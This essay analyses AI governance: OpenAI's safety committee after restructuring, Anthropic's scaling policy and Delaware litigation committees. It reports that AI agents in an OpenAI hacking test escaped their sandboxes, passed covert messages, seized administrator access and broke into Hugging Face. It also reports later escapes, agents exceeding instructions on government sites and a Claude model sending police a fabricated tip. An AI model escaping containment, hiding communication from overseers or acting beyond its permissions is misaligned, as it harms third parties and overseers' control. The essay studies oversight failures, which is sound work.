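
In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. An earlier plan would have ended that control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, both agreed not to object, on condition of promises from OpenAI.

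The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, contains these terms for the SSC:

- It stays a committee of the nonprofit and keeps the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
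- It can require protective measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.
- The company must lend the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
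- The nonprofit must warn the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced nearly the same terms the next day.

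The Safety and Security Committee's most important power is to halt a release regardless of the thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model below the High threshold needs no special safeguards, and the chief executive can approve a model over the Safety Advisory Group's objection. The committee can stop the release in both cases. The agreements describe this power as the committee's and don't mention the full board.

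The approval right is harder to assess because the memorandum describes it as consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution. Kolter thought the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important roles* (O'Brien, 2025).

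Neither agreement sets a deadline for the SSC's decisions or says whether a model must be held back while the committee deliberates. The California Attorney General can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco for breaking the terms, but he gets only advance notice of changes to the committee's authority and can't veto them.

### The two known requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the SSC could request delays, but declined to say whether it ever had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, O'Brien reported. He answered the question on 12 May 2026 as a witness in Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who have criticised the restructuring, quotes the court transcript. Kolter testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information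 or data before its final review had also delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that any of OpenAI's safety committees has held up a release. Asking for more data before deciding is part of a committee's job, and it keeps the model off the market in the meantime. His mention of a final review also suggests that, in practice, a major release waits until the SSC has finished reviewing it.

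The public still doesn't know which two models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why, or whether OpenAI changed them before releasing them. Kolter's description would fit a two-day delay over a missing test result as well as a two-month delay because a model was dangerous.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they didn't much mind. The low number of formal requests is also ambiguous. A powerful committee might rarely need to intervene, because executives who expect the SSC to object may fix a model before they bring it forward. Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial in which OpenAI was a defendant, so he had some reason to present it as effective.

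All the delays he described involved models OpenAI was preparing to release, but the most serious safety incident of 2026 mainly involved a model it never meant to release.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that can take actions on a computer. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes could fetch software packages from a service called Artifactory, and the agents used that service to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet.

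The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter account of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a message asking others for a missing file | No reported response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
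| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | After an alert, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and noticed the message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents knocked Artifactory offline | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages |
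| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents found leaked Hugging Face credentials and used them to break into its servers | No reported response |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack. OpenAI, which was a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | An alert on 19 July led staff to connect the two cases on 20 July. They stopped the test, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day |

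At least three groups at OpenAI had some of the relevant information before the break-in. The team that saw the message board in late May had the earliest warning, and the responders of 27 June knew that agents were using it during a hacking test. But OpenAI says that when Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed or see why the messages mattered. They treated the failure as a security breach, repaired the damage and let the tests resume.

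OpenAI has admitted that it escalated early warnings poorly and that some should have led to an earlier response. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A missed warning or a buried question

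A committee can stall a question only after someone refers it, and nothing published shows that OpenAI's staff referred this one. On 27 June the on-call staff considered whether to stop the test and made a decision, though it looks bad in hindsight. The team that noticed the message board in May does not seem to have asked anyone for a decision. On this evidence, people received a warning, did not understand how serious it was, and failed to pass it to those who might have understood.

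An unanswered, dated message asking a manager to stop the tests would change that conclusion. No such message has come to light, but OpenAI wrote the main accounts. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, mainly studied the models' behaviour rather than which staff told whom. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This suggests that more people knew about the problem than the official timeline implies, but one remark is weak evidence of that and no evidence of deliberate delay.

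A discharge rule would have done nothing here, because no committee was holding the matter. OpenAI needed a rule that automatically sent certain events to somebody senior, and another that stopped the tests until that person decided. Instead, the tests continued by default unless somebody stopped them, so each misunderstanding gave the agents more time.

OpenAI's plan from August includes some of this. The company promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The most severe alerts also come under its 30-minute rule for pausing activity. The published outline sets no point at which anyone must tell the SSC.

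### What reached the committee

All the SSC involvement in the incident that OpenAI has disclosed came after 20 July. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the SSC was overseeing the investigation and that the company was regularly briefing the committee on emergency restrictions in its research systems. A week later, OpenAI promised to take the finished review to the SSC and the SAG. The technical report adds only that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance processes.

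Nobody has disclosed when the SSC first heard about the message board, or whether anyone told it about the June alert or the restart on 7 July. The committee doesn't seem to have published any findings of its own.

When OpenAI's own models seize administrator access, a committee responsible for overseeing "model development and deployment" should probably hear about it before the tests restart. A few directors can't reasonably look at every security alert in a company of OpenAI's size, but this kind of case is unusual enough to bring to them. OpenAI's published description of the committee's routine focuses on briefings about major releases, and a research prototype would not have prompted one.

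### The two pauses in training

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a different model that it did intend to release, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

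OpenAI paused training a second time after another escape. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its filtering of internet address lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

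OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the training pause from 20 September to 1 October. The public learned of it on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

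Condon dates the first pause to July, a month before OpenAI announced one. The dates may differ because of what counts as a pause, since on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training of the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

A pause reverses the usual default, so training waits until somebody approves a restart. Both pauses were over within weeks.

The weak point is the decision to restart, because OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The SSC would be an obvious body to check that judgement, and its approval right may well cover the restart of a dangerous training run. But OpenAI has not said whether the committee ordered, approved or was only told about either pause. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop training when it is worried enough,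 but they are almost no evidence of the SSC's influence.

### Time, staff and divided loyalties

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and some have demanding jobs elsewhere. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora, a question-and-answer website. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's announced hires mostly worked on grants and general operations, and it had no chief executive of its own.

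Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, gave a similar impression at the Musk trial when he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the SSC's role, but it was an odd way to describe a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

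If the SSC is short of staff, the nonprofit can demand help from the company under the California agreement, and the nonprofit's own board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. If the SSC still lacks staff, either nobody has asked for them or the board has not insisted. However, employees lent by the company would eventually return to the managers whose decisions they had been examining, so the SSC would do better to hire a few people of its own.

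The two boards also overlap almost completely. In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the SSC. He was counted because Quora's chatbot service is a large customer of OpenAI. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions should help, as should the annual training on their duties that the agreements require. But outsiders can't easily check a director's reasons, and directors may not always notice when money influences their judgement.

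Both agreements tried to reduce the overlap by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September, about seven weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards.

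That seems to meet the requirement. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which a strict reader could take to mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025, and Christiano was not. But the clause was presumably meant to add another independent director, and he is one.

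Christiano also adds technical knowledge. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has helped the US government evaluate frontier models. According to the Foundation's notice, he still advises the government, and he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and model evaluations in that job. A director with his background is more likely to notice a missing test result or a safeguard that would not work. He can't make up for a lack of staff alone, particularly if he is also part-time.

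The California agreement also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain had found no such report by September 2026, and asked OpenAI to use the first one to disclose when the SSC had delayed a model and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the report by early December. If it hasn't, it has missed one of the few deadlines in the agreement that outsiders can check.

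### Taking a matter from the executives

The SSC can take up a question that OpenAI's executives are delaying. The Preparedness Framework lets it review the leadership's decisions and demand reports and information, and the 2025 agreements also let it require protective measures. If executives had spent a year considering an age check for ChatGPT while still selling the product without one, the SSC could ask for the evidence, set a deadline for a decision and, if the executives missed it, require the age check. A majority of its members would presumably be enough, which makes this far easier than collecting 218 signatures in the House.

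The committee's remit could be wide. Kolter told the Associated Press that it considers everything from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots' effect on people's mental health. It could perhaps have demanded a decision on the text watermark too, but OpenAI has never published a definition of "safety and security", and its executives might have argued that the term didn't cover student cheating.

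The committee can only call up what it knows about. Its information comes from briefings by OpenAI's leaders, meetings with representatives of the safety and security teams, and Kolter's access to the company's board. A proposal that a manager has quietly put aside may never come up there. Much depends on whether the briefings are reliable, and Tasha McCauley testified that the earlier board could not rely on what Altman told it. Meetings with the safety teams are a better source of bad news, but OpenAI has not published any rule that lets an employee put a question on the committee's agenda or find out whether the committee has received it.

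### Taking a matter from the committee

The chief executive cannot discharge the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The filibuster clause in the Preparedness Framework lets him decide without the Safety Advisory Group, but does not mention the SSC. The company's board has no say over the SSC's membership because the committee belongs to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's full board can probably take a matter back from the SSC, since a board usually keeps power over its own committees. Whether it needs more than a simple majority depends on documents that OpenAI has not published. With Christiano, the board has 11 members, five of whom sit on the SSC, assuming nobody else has joined or left. The other six, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If a simple majority is enough, those six could take a release decision away from the SSC and approve the release, even if all five SSC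 members wanted to keep it on hold.

The six would have legal reasons to hesitate. They would have to decide on the basis of the mission alone, and they would have to notify the California Attorney General before making a material change to the SSC's authority. But overruling the committee about one model might not count as such a change, so they might not have to notify anyone. A promise to notify the Attorney General whenever the board overrules the SSC would close this gap.

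Nobody outside the board can make the SSC decide. Employees have no published way to force a decision. An attorney general can enforce the agreements, but the SSC has no deadline, so it does not break them by being slow. Delay probably does little harm when the SSC is reviewing a new model, because the executives want to release the model and will complain if they have to wait. Delay is worse when the SSC is reviewing an incident or a missing safeguard and the company can carry on as before. The executives then have no reason to hurry the SSC, and the employees who do have a reason may not know that it is reviewing the matter.

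## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, board and trust

OpenAI's board committee can halt a release over the chief executive's objection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead gives most safety decisions to its chief executive and a staff member called the responsible scaling officer. The board and a separate trust usually hear about a decision afterwards. Two people can settle a question faster than a committee, but they can also leave it unanswered without anyone voting to delay it.

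The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems that people rely on.

### Who writes, who decides and who hears about it

Anthropic's main safety document is the Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. It goes through four steps:

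1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks some outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the officer read the report and the feedback. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release models that depend on it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of the directors.

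The fourth step would have helped the two Google reviewers whose recommendation against Bard disappeared from the evaluation. At Anthropic, the board should see what the internal critics wrote, but only after the decision.

Besides approving reports, the officer approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, receives complaints and interprets the rules when they are unclear. In a club, the chair, the committee and the members would share these powers.

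Read literally, the policy requires both the chief executive and the officer to agree. It has no equivalent of OpenAI's filibuster clause and no rule for what happens if they disagree, so the officer could presumably hold up a release by refusing to approve it. But the officer is an employee, and the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive has that power, the officer's veto is weaker.

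Anthropic might justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. A stricter rule makes sense here because almost any company can make this argument once a rival has moved first. However, someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the responsible scaling officer.

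### Where the policy sets a time limit

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Publishing a Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Publishing an analysis of a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks | 30 days after Anthropic determines that it does |
| Decision by the chief executive and the officer | None |
| Telling the board and the trust | "Promptly" |
| Approval by the board and the trust, when the policy requires it | None |
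| Comments from an external reviewer, when there is one | Anthropic asks for them within 30 days |
| Investigating a complaint that someone broke the policy | "Promptly", with quarterly updates to the board |

The first row puts some indirect pressure on the third. Anthropic can't publish a Risk Report until the two executives approve it, so they would break the policy if they held one back for much more than six months.

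Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer must still approve the release, so a slow officer delays the product, as a slow review does at OpenAI. For models that only employees use, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment.

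A weakness of the 30-day limit is that the clock starts only when Anthropic reaches a conclusion about the model, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching one.

The threshold for automated AI research leaves a lot of room for judgment. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

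Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

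None of this is good evidence of stalling. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable. The timing matters because Anthropic takes on duties when it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. For example, if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, the company must obtain a full external review. The November announcement concerned future models, so it may not have triggered that duty yet.

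### What the 2026 rewrite changed

The versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force until February 2026 contained a firmer promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed temporary measures if a model needed stricter safeguards that the company couldn't introduce immediately.

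Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet that industry-wide standard alone. It still promises to delay its models in some circumstances, for instance if it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

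The rewrite also changed what happens when a safeguard is late. Under the old promise, an unfinished safeguard could hold up a model, so executives who wanted the model had a reason to get the safeguard finished. Many safeguards are now goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company has to report a missed goal, which is embarrassing, but missing one does not in itself stop a model.

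The blogger thezvi accepted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can have one list for itself and another for everybody. But he thought Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to do what it wants to require of others, and wrote, "I don't read the current framework as causing that to happen."

Anthropic answers that the old promise could have made the world less safe. If one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has "made many mistakes", but maintains that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

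The competition argument is serious, and it would justify refusing to promise an indefinite pause. It is a less persuasive reason to set no time limit on a decision, because a company that decides quickly can still decide to go ahead.

Anthropic has also missed a deadline it did set. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after a three-month limit. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. An assembly might likewise give more time to a committee that was plainly working. It helps that Anthropic disclosed such a small lapse, but a company that sets its own deadlines can always extend them.

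Two later changes affected who can check the decisions. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust regular briefings and the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July, version 3.4 required Anthropic to share the completely unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, and the rest now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

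On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's promises about competitors don't seem to have required the pause, which supports the company's claim that it will hold back voluntarily. Amodei still opposes pausing development. Under the policy, he and the responsible scaling officer would also decide when releases resume, unless the board stepped in.

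### Reporting a breach

Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or by name. They must be able to take it to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation.

The policy does not name an investigator. Since one of the officer's duties is "receiving and addressing" these reports, the officer probably handles most of them.

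If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under an earlier version described by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, such reports went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. The new rule is better, but it does not require the board member who receives the report to be independent of management.

The policy has no special process for reports about the chief executive. An employee could send one to the officer, who makes the most important decisions jointly with him, or to another executive, who probably works for him. Anthropic also has a more detailed reporting policy, updated in March 2026. The company's summary of it mentions more channels and a way to make informal inquiries, but no separate route for complaints about the chief executive.

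The quarterly update to the board is the document's best protection against reports being buried. It covers every report, whether or not the investigation confirmed a breach, so an officer who ignored a complaint would have to leave it out of the update or explain to the directors why it was unresolved. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, without waiting for the next update.

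But all this applies only to noncompliance. If an engineer proposes a new safeguard in January and has heard nothing by June, nobody has broken the policy, because nobody had a duty to answer. A complaint would probably fail even if the engineer was right about the safeguard.

### The trust, the founders and the shareholders

If the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer delayed a decision, the board could take it over. A board normally has authority over the executives it employs, and nothing in the policy removes that authority. A simple majority of directors would ordinarily be enough.

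The trust chooses that majority. Anthropic designed it as a body of five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, who would have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it set out how the trust would fit with the new shareholders. Fortune's article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* described the arrangement:

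| Who | What they control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board | Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock; the trust's power has no end date but can be amended |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share | Ends once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | Almost nothing | The founders can outvote all other shareholders combined |

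The trust cannot order the executives to decide. It can get an external review of a Risk Report for a second opinion, and it can refuse its approval when the argument about competitors' models plays a major role. But refusing approval blocks a decision, and a trust worried about a missing safeguard would want to force one. Its remaining option is to elect directors who will make the executives decide.

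That route is slow and indirect. Suppose the trust has elected four of the board's seven members. If the four agree that the executives have taken too long, they can demand an answer at the next meeting. If they don't agree, the trustees can try to persuade them, or choose different people when they next have the chance. Either way, the trustees first have to find out that a question exists. The policy requires the company to brief them but provides no way for an employee to bring them a stalled question.

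The trust can at least speak in public. It contributed the closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year. If a decision were overdue, the trustees could say so there, which might be more effective than a formal power they hesitate to use.

The founders' 50.1% of the vote matters more for the rules about who decides than for ordinary safety decisions, because shareholders don't usually vote on whether to release a model. If an amendment to the trust's power needed only a majority of shareholder votes, the founders, including Dario Amodei, could pass it alone. If it needed a larger majority or the trustees' consent, the trust would be much safer. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their vote.

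Public shareholders have no comparable power. While the structure lasts, they have less than half the votes, so even if all of them wanted the company to settle a safety question, they could not form a majority as House members can when they sign a discharge petition.

Giving the public so little control may well be good for safety, since shareholders usually want products released. But outsiders who notice that a protection has stalled have to persuade the directors, trustees or founders to act.

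### How long the false murder tip took to come out

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set it to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

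The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) noted from Anthropic's account that the page had no description of the killer. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

The false homicide tip received by the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website is far too small a matter for the Responsible Scaling Policy, but its dates are unusually clear. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), relying on the local station 6abc, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

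| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Anthropic nor the police had noticed the tip | 18 July to 28 September | 72 days |
| Anthropic knew, but had not told the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 days |
| The police knew, but Anthropic had not published its report | 7 to 9 October | 2 days |

So detection took up nearly nine tenths of the 81 days before the police heard. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", a criticism that applies mostly to Anthropic's monitoring. On 30 July, 12 days after the tip, the company had published a report on other incidents in its cybersecurity tests. That investigation may not have covered the kind of test that produced the tip, but it should have prompted the company to check other tests with internet access.

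The nine days of internal handling are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered several kinds of misbehaviour, and some cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. Sorting out which cases were real, and whom to tell, could easily take nine days. But the Philadelphia tip named a police website, and one phone call could have warned the department while the investigation continued. If the tip had not gone to spam, detectives might have spent those days looking for a nonexistent witness.

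The dates do not suggest concealment. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, and might never have found it. There is also no published sign that an employee asked to notify the police sooner and a manager set the request aside. However, Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed who handled the matter or when the responsible scaling officer and the board heard of it.

Anthropic considered the impact of all these cases minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, while the police department stressed that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Both views are fair, but how serious a company thinks an incident is tends to affect how quickly it tells anyone, which is a good reason to set the time limit beforehand. California law sets time limits for reporting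 much graver incidents.

A discharge rule could not have shortened the first 72 days of the delay, when no one had noticed the tip. A rule that Anthropic must warn an affected outsider within, say, two days of discovery would have saved about a week. Anthropic addressed the longer part of the delay by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Researchers who need the internet for their tests now have a reason to get the monitoring fixed, although Anthropic itself will judge when it works well enough.

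## Delaware's special litigation committees

At Anthropic, the chief executive is one of the two people who decide whether the company's models are safe enough to release. Judges in Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company are all incorporated, have dealt with a similar conflict of interest for more than 40 years. When a shareholder sues directors for harming their company, the board can refer the lawsuit to a special litigation committee of directors who had no part in the alleged wrong. The committee investigates and may then ask the court to end the suit. Members could use this power to shield their colleagues from an embarrassing case, so a judge first checks whether the members could be impartial.

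### Suing on the company's behalf

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on behalf of the company, usually because the people who run it won't, and any damages go to the company. Ordinarily the board decides whether the company sues, and under the business judgment rule courts accept decisions that directors make in good faith and without a personal stake. The shareholder must therefore first ask the board to sue, unless asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors would have to sue themselves.

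A board in that position once had no way to end the suit. According to J.L.M.'s law journal note *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review*, a federal court accepted in 1976 that a committee of uninvolved directors at Exxon could decide not to sue their colleagues. Other federal courts followed, and most did not ask whether the committee's decision was reasonable.

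### Zapata v. Maldonado

William Maldonado sued ten directors of the Zapata Corporation in 1975. He alleged that they had brought forward the date for exercising stock options to save themselves tax, which cost the company a tax deduction of similar size. Four years later the board formed a committee of two new directors and made the committee's decision final, with no review by the rest of the board. The committee recommended dismissing Maldonado's suit and the related ones.

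It gave 12 reasons. Some concerned the case itself, such as the apparent lack of merit in the claims. Others, including the cost, the publicity, the waste of managers' time and the effect on staff morale, would apply to almost any suit against senior people. An executive could give much the same reasons for not pursuing an awkward safety question.

Delaware's Supreme Court took a middle course in 1981. The lower court had held that directors could not end such a suit merely by deciding that it was bad for the company, while most federal courts had let committees do exactly that. The Supreme Court let the committee ask for dismissal, but on these terms:

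1. The committee investigates and asks the court to end the suit.
2. The company has to show that the committee was independent, acted in good faith, and reached its conclusion on reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation. The shareholder doesn't have to prove the opposite. If the evidence leaves a real factual doubt about any of these points, the suit goes on.
3. If the company succeeds, the judge can end the suit, or can first make an independent judgement about whether ending it would be good for the company.

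Under the third step, a committee can do everything right and still lose. J.L.M. thought this might go too far because it lets judges make business decisions, and suggested that requiring the board to prove its decision reasonable might be enough. New York's courts defer more to these committees, and Weidner (2022) treats the two states' rules as the main contrasting models for the rest of the country.

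Delaware's court worried about directors judging fellow directors. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Issues Reminder Regarding Utility of Properly Formed SLCs* (2021) quotes its concern about "a 'there but for the grace of God go I' empathy". A director can easily imagine being accused next, and so may go easy on a colleague without being dishonest.

### The two Stanford professors

A 2003 case about the software company Oracle showed how demanding the independence test could be. In January 2001 four Oracle directors sold shares worth more than $930 million, nearly all of them owned by the chief executive, Larry Ellison. On 1 March the company announced it had missed its profit forecast, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Shareholders alleged that the four had traded on inside information.

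Oracle formed its committee in February 2002. The two members, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, were tenured Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report concluded that the four directors had not known Oracle would miss its forecast. The committee had a clear question, ample resources and a court waiting for its answer, so it would be hard to accuse it of failing to study the matter.

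The judge nevertheless refused to end the suit, because of the members' connections to the people they were investigating. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, described these ties:

- Michael Boskin, one of the four, was also a Stanford professor. He had taught Grundfest in the 1970s, and they both sat on the steering committee of an economic research institute at the university.
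- Donald Lucas chaired that institute's advisory board. He had given Stanford $4.1 million, and a family foundation he chaired had given another $11.7 million. He had also given the law school $50,000 after Grundfest made a speech at his request, and about half of that went to Grundfest's research.
- Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford, and he had discussed funding a scholarship programme there with a proposed budget of $170 million.

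The committee's report had mentioned only Boskin's job and some of Lucas's gifts. The shareholders' lawyers found the rest by obtaining documents and questioning witnesses.

The professors' best argument for their independence was that they had tenure. Neither the accused directors nor Stanford could dismiss them for their decision, and raising money was not part of their jobs. The committee argued that directors lose their independence only when somebody dominates and controls them. Strine answered with two hypothetical brothers on the same board, both successful and strong-willed. Neither controls the other, but no sensible person would ask one to investigate the other. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote, and courts should not assume that directors have "unusual social bravery".

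The judge let the suit continue because the connections would have been on Grundfest's mind, even though he might have been harder on his old teacher than a stranger would have been. The judge did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith or that their ties would make them lenient, and he did not decide whether anybody had traded illegally.

The committee's work also held up similar suits in California, which were still on hold when Strine ruled, more than 16 months after Oracle formed the committee. Pausing the suits while the committee worked favoured the accused directors, whatever the committee intended. But the committee could not have kept control of the litigation indefinitely, because an earlier ruling had given it control only for as long as it reasonably needed.

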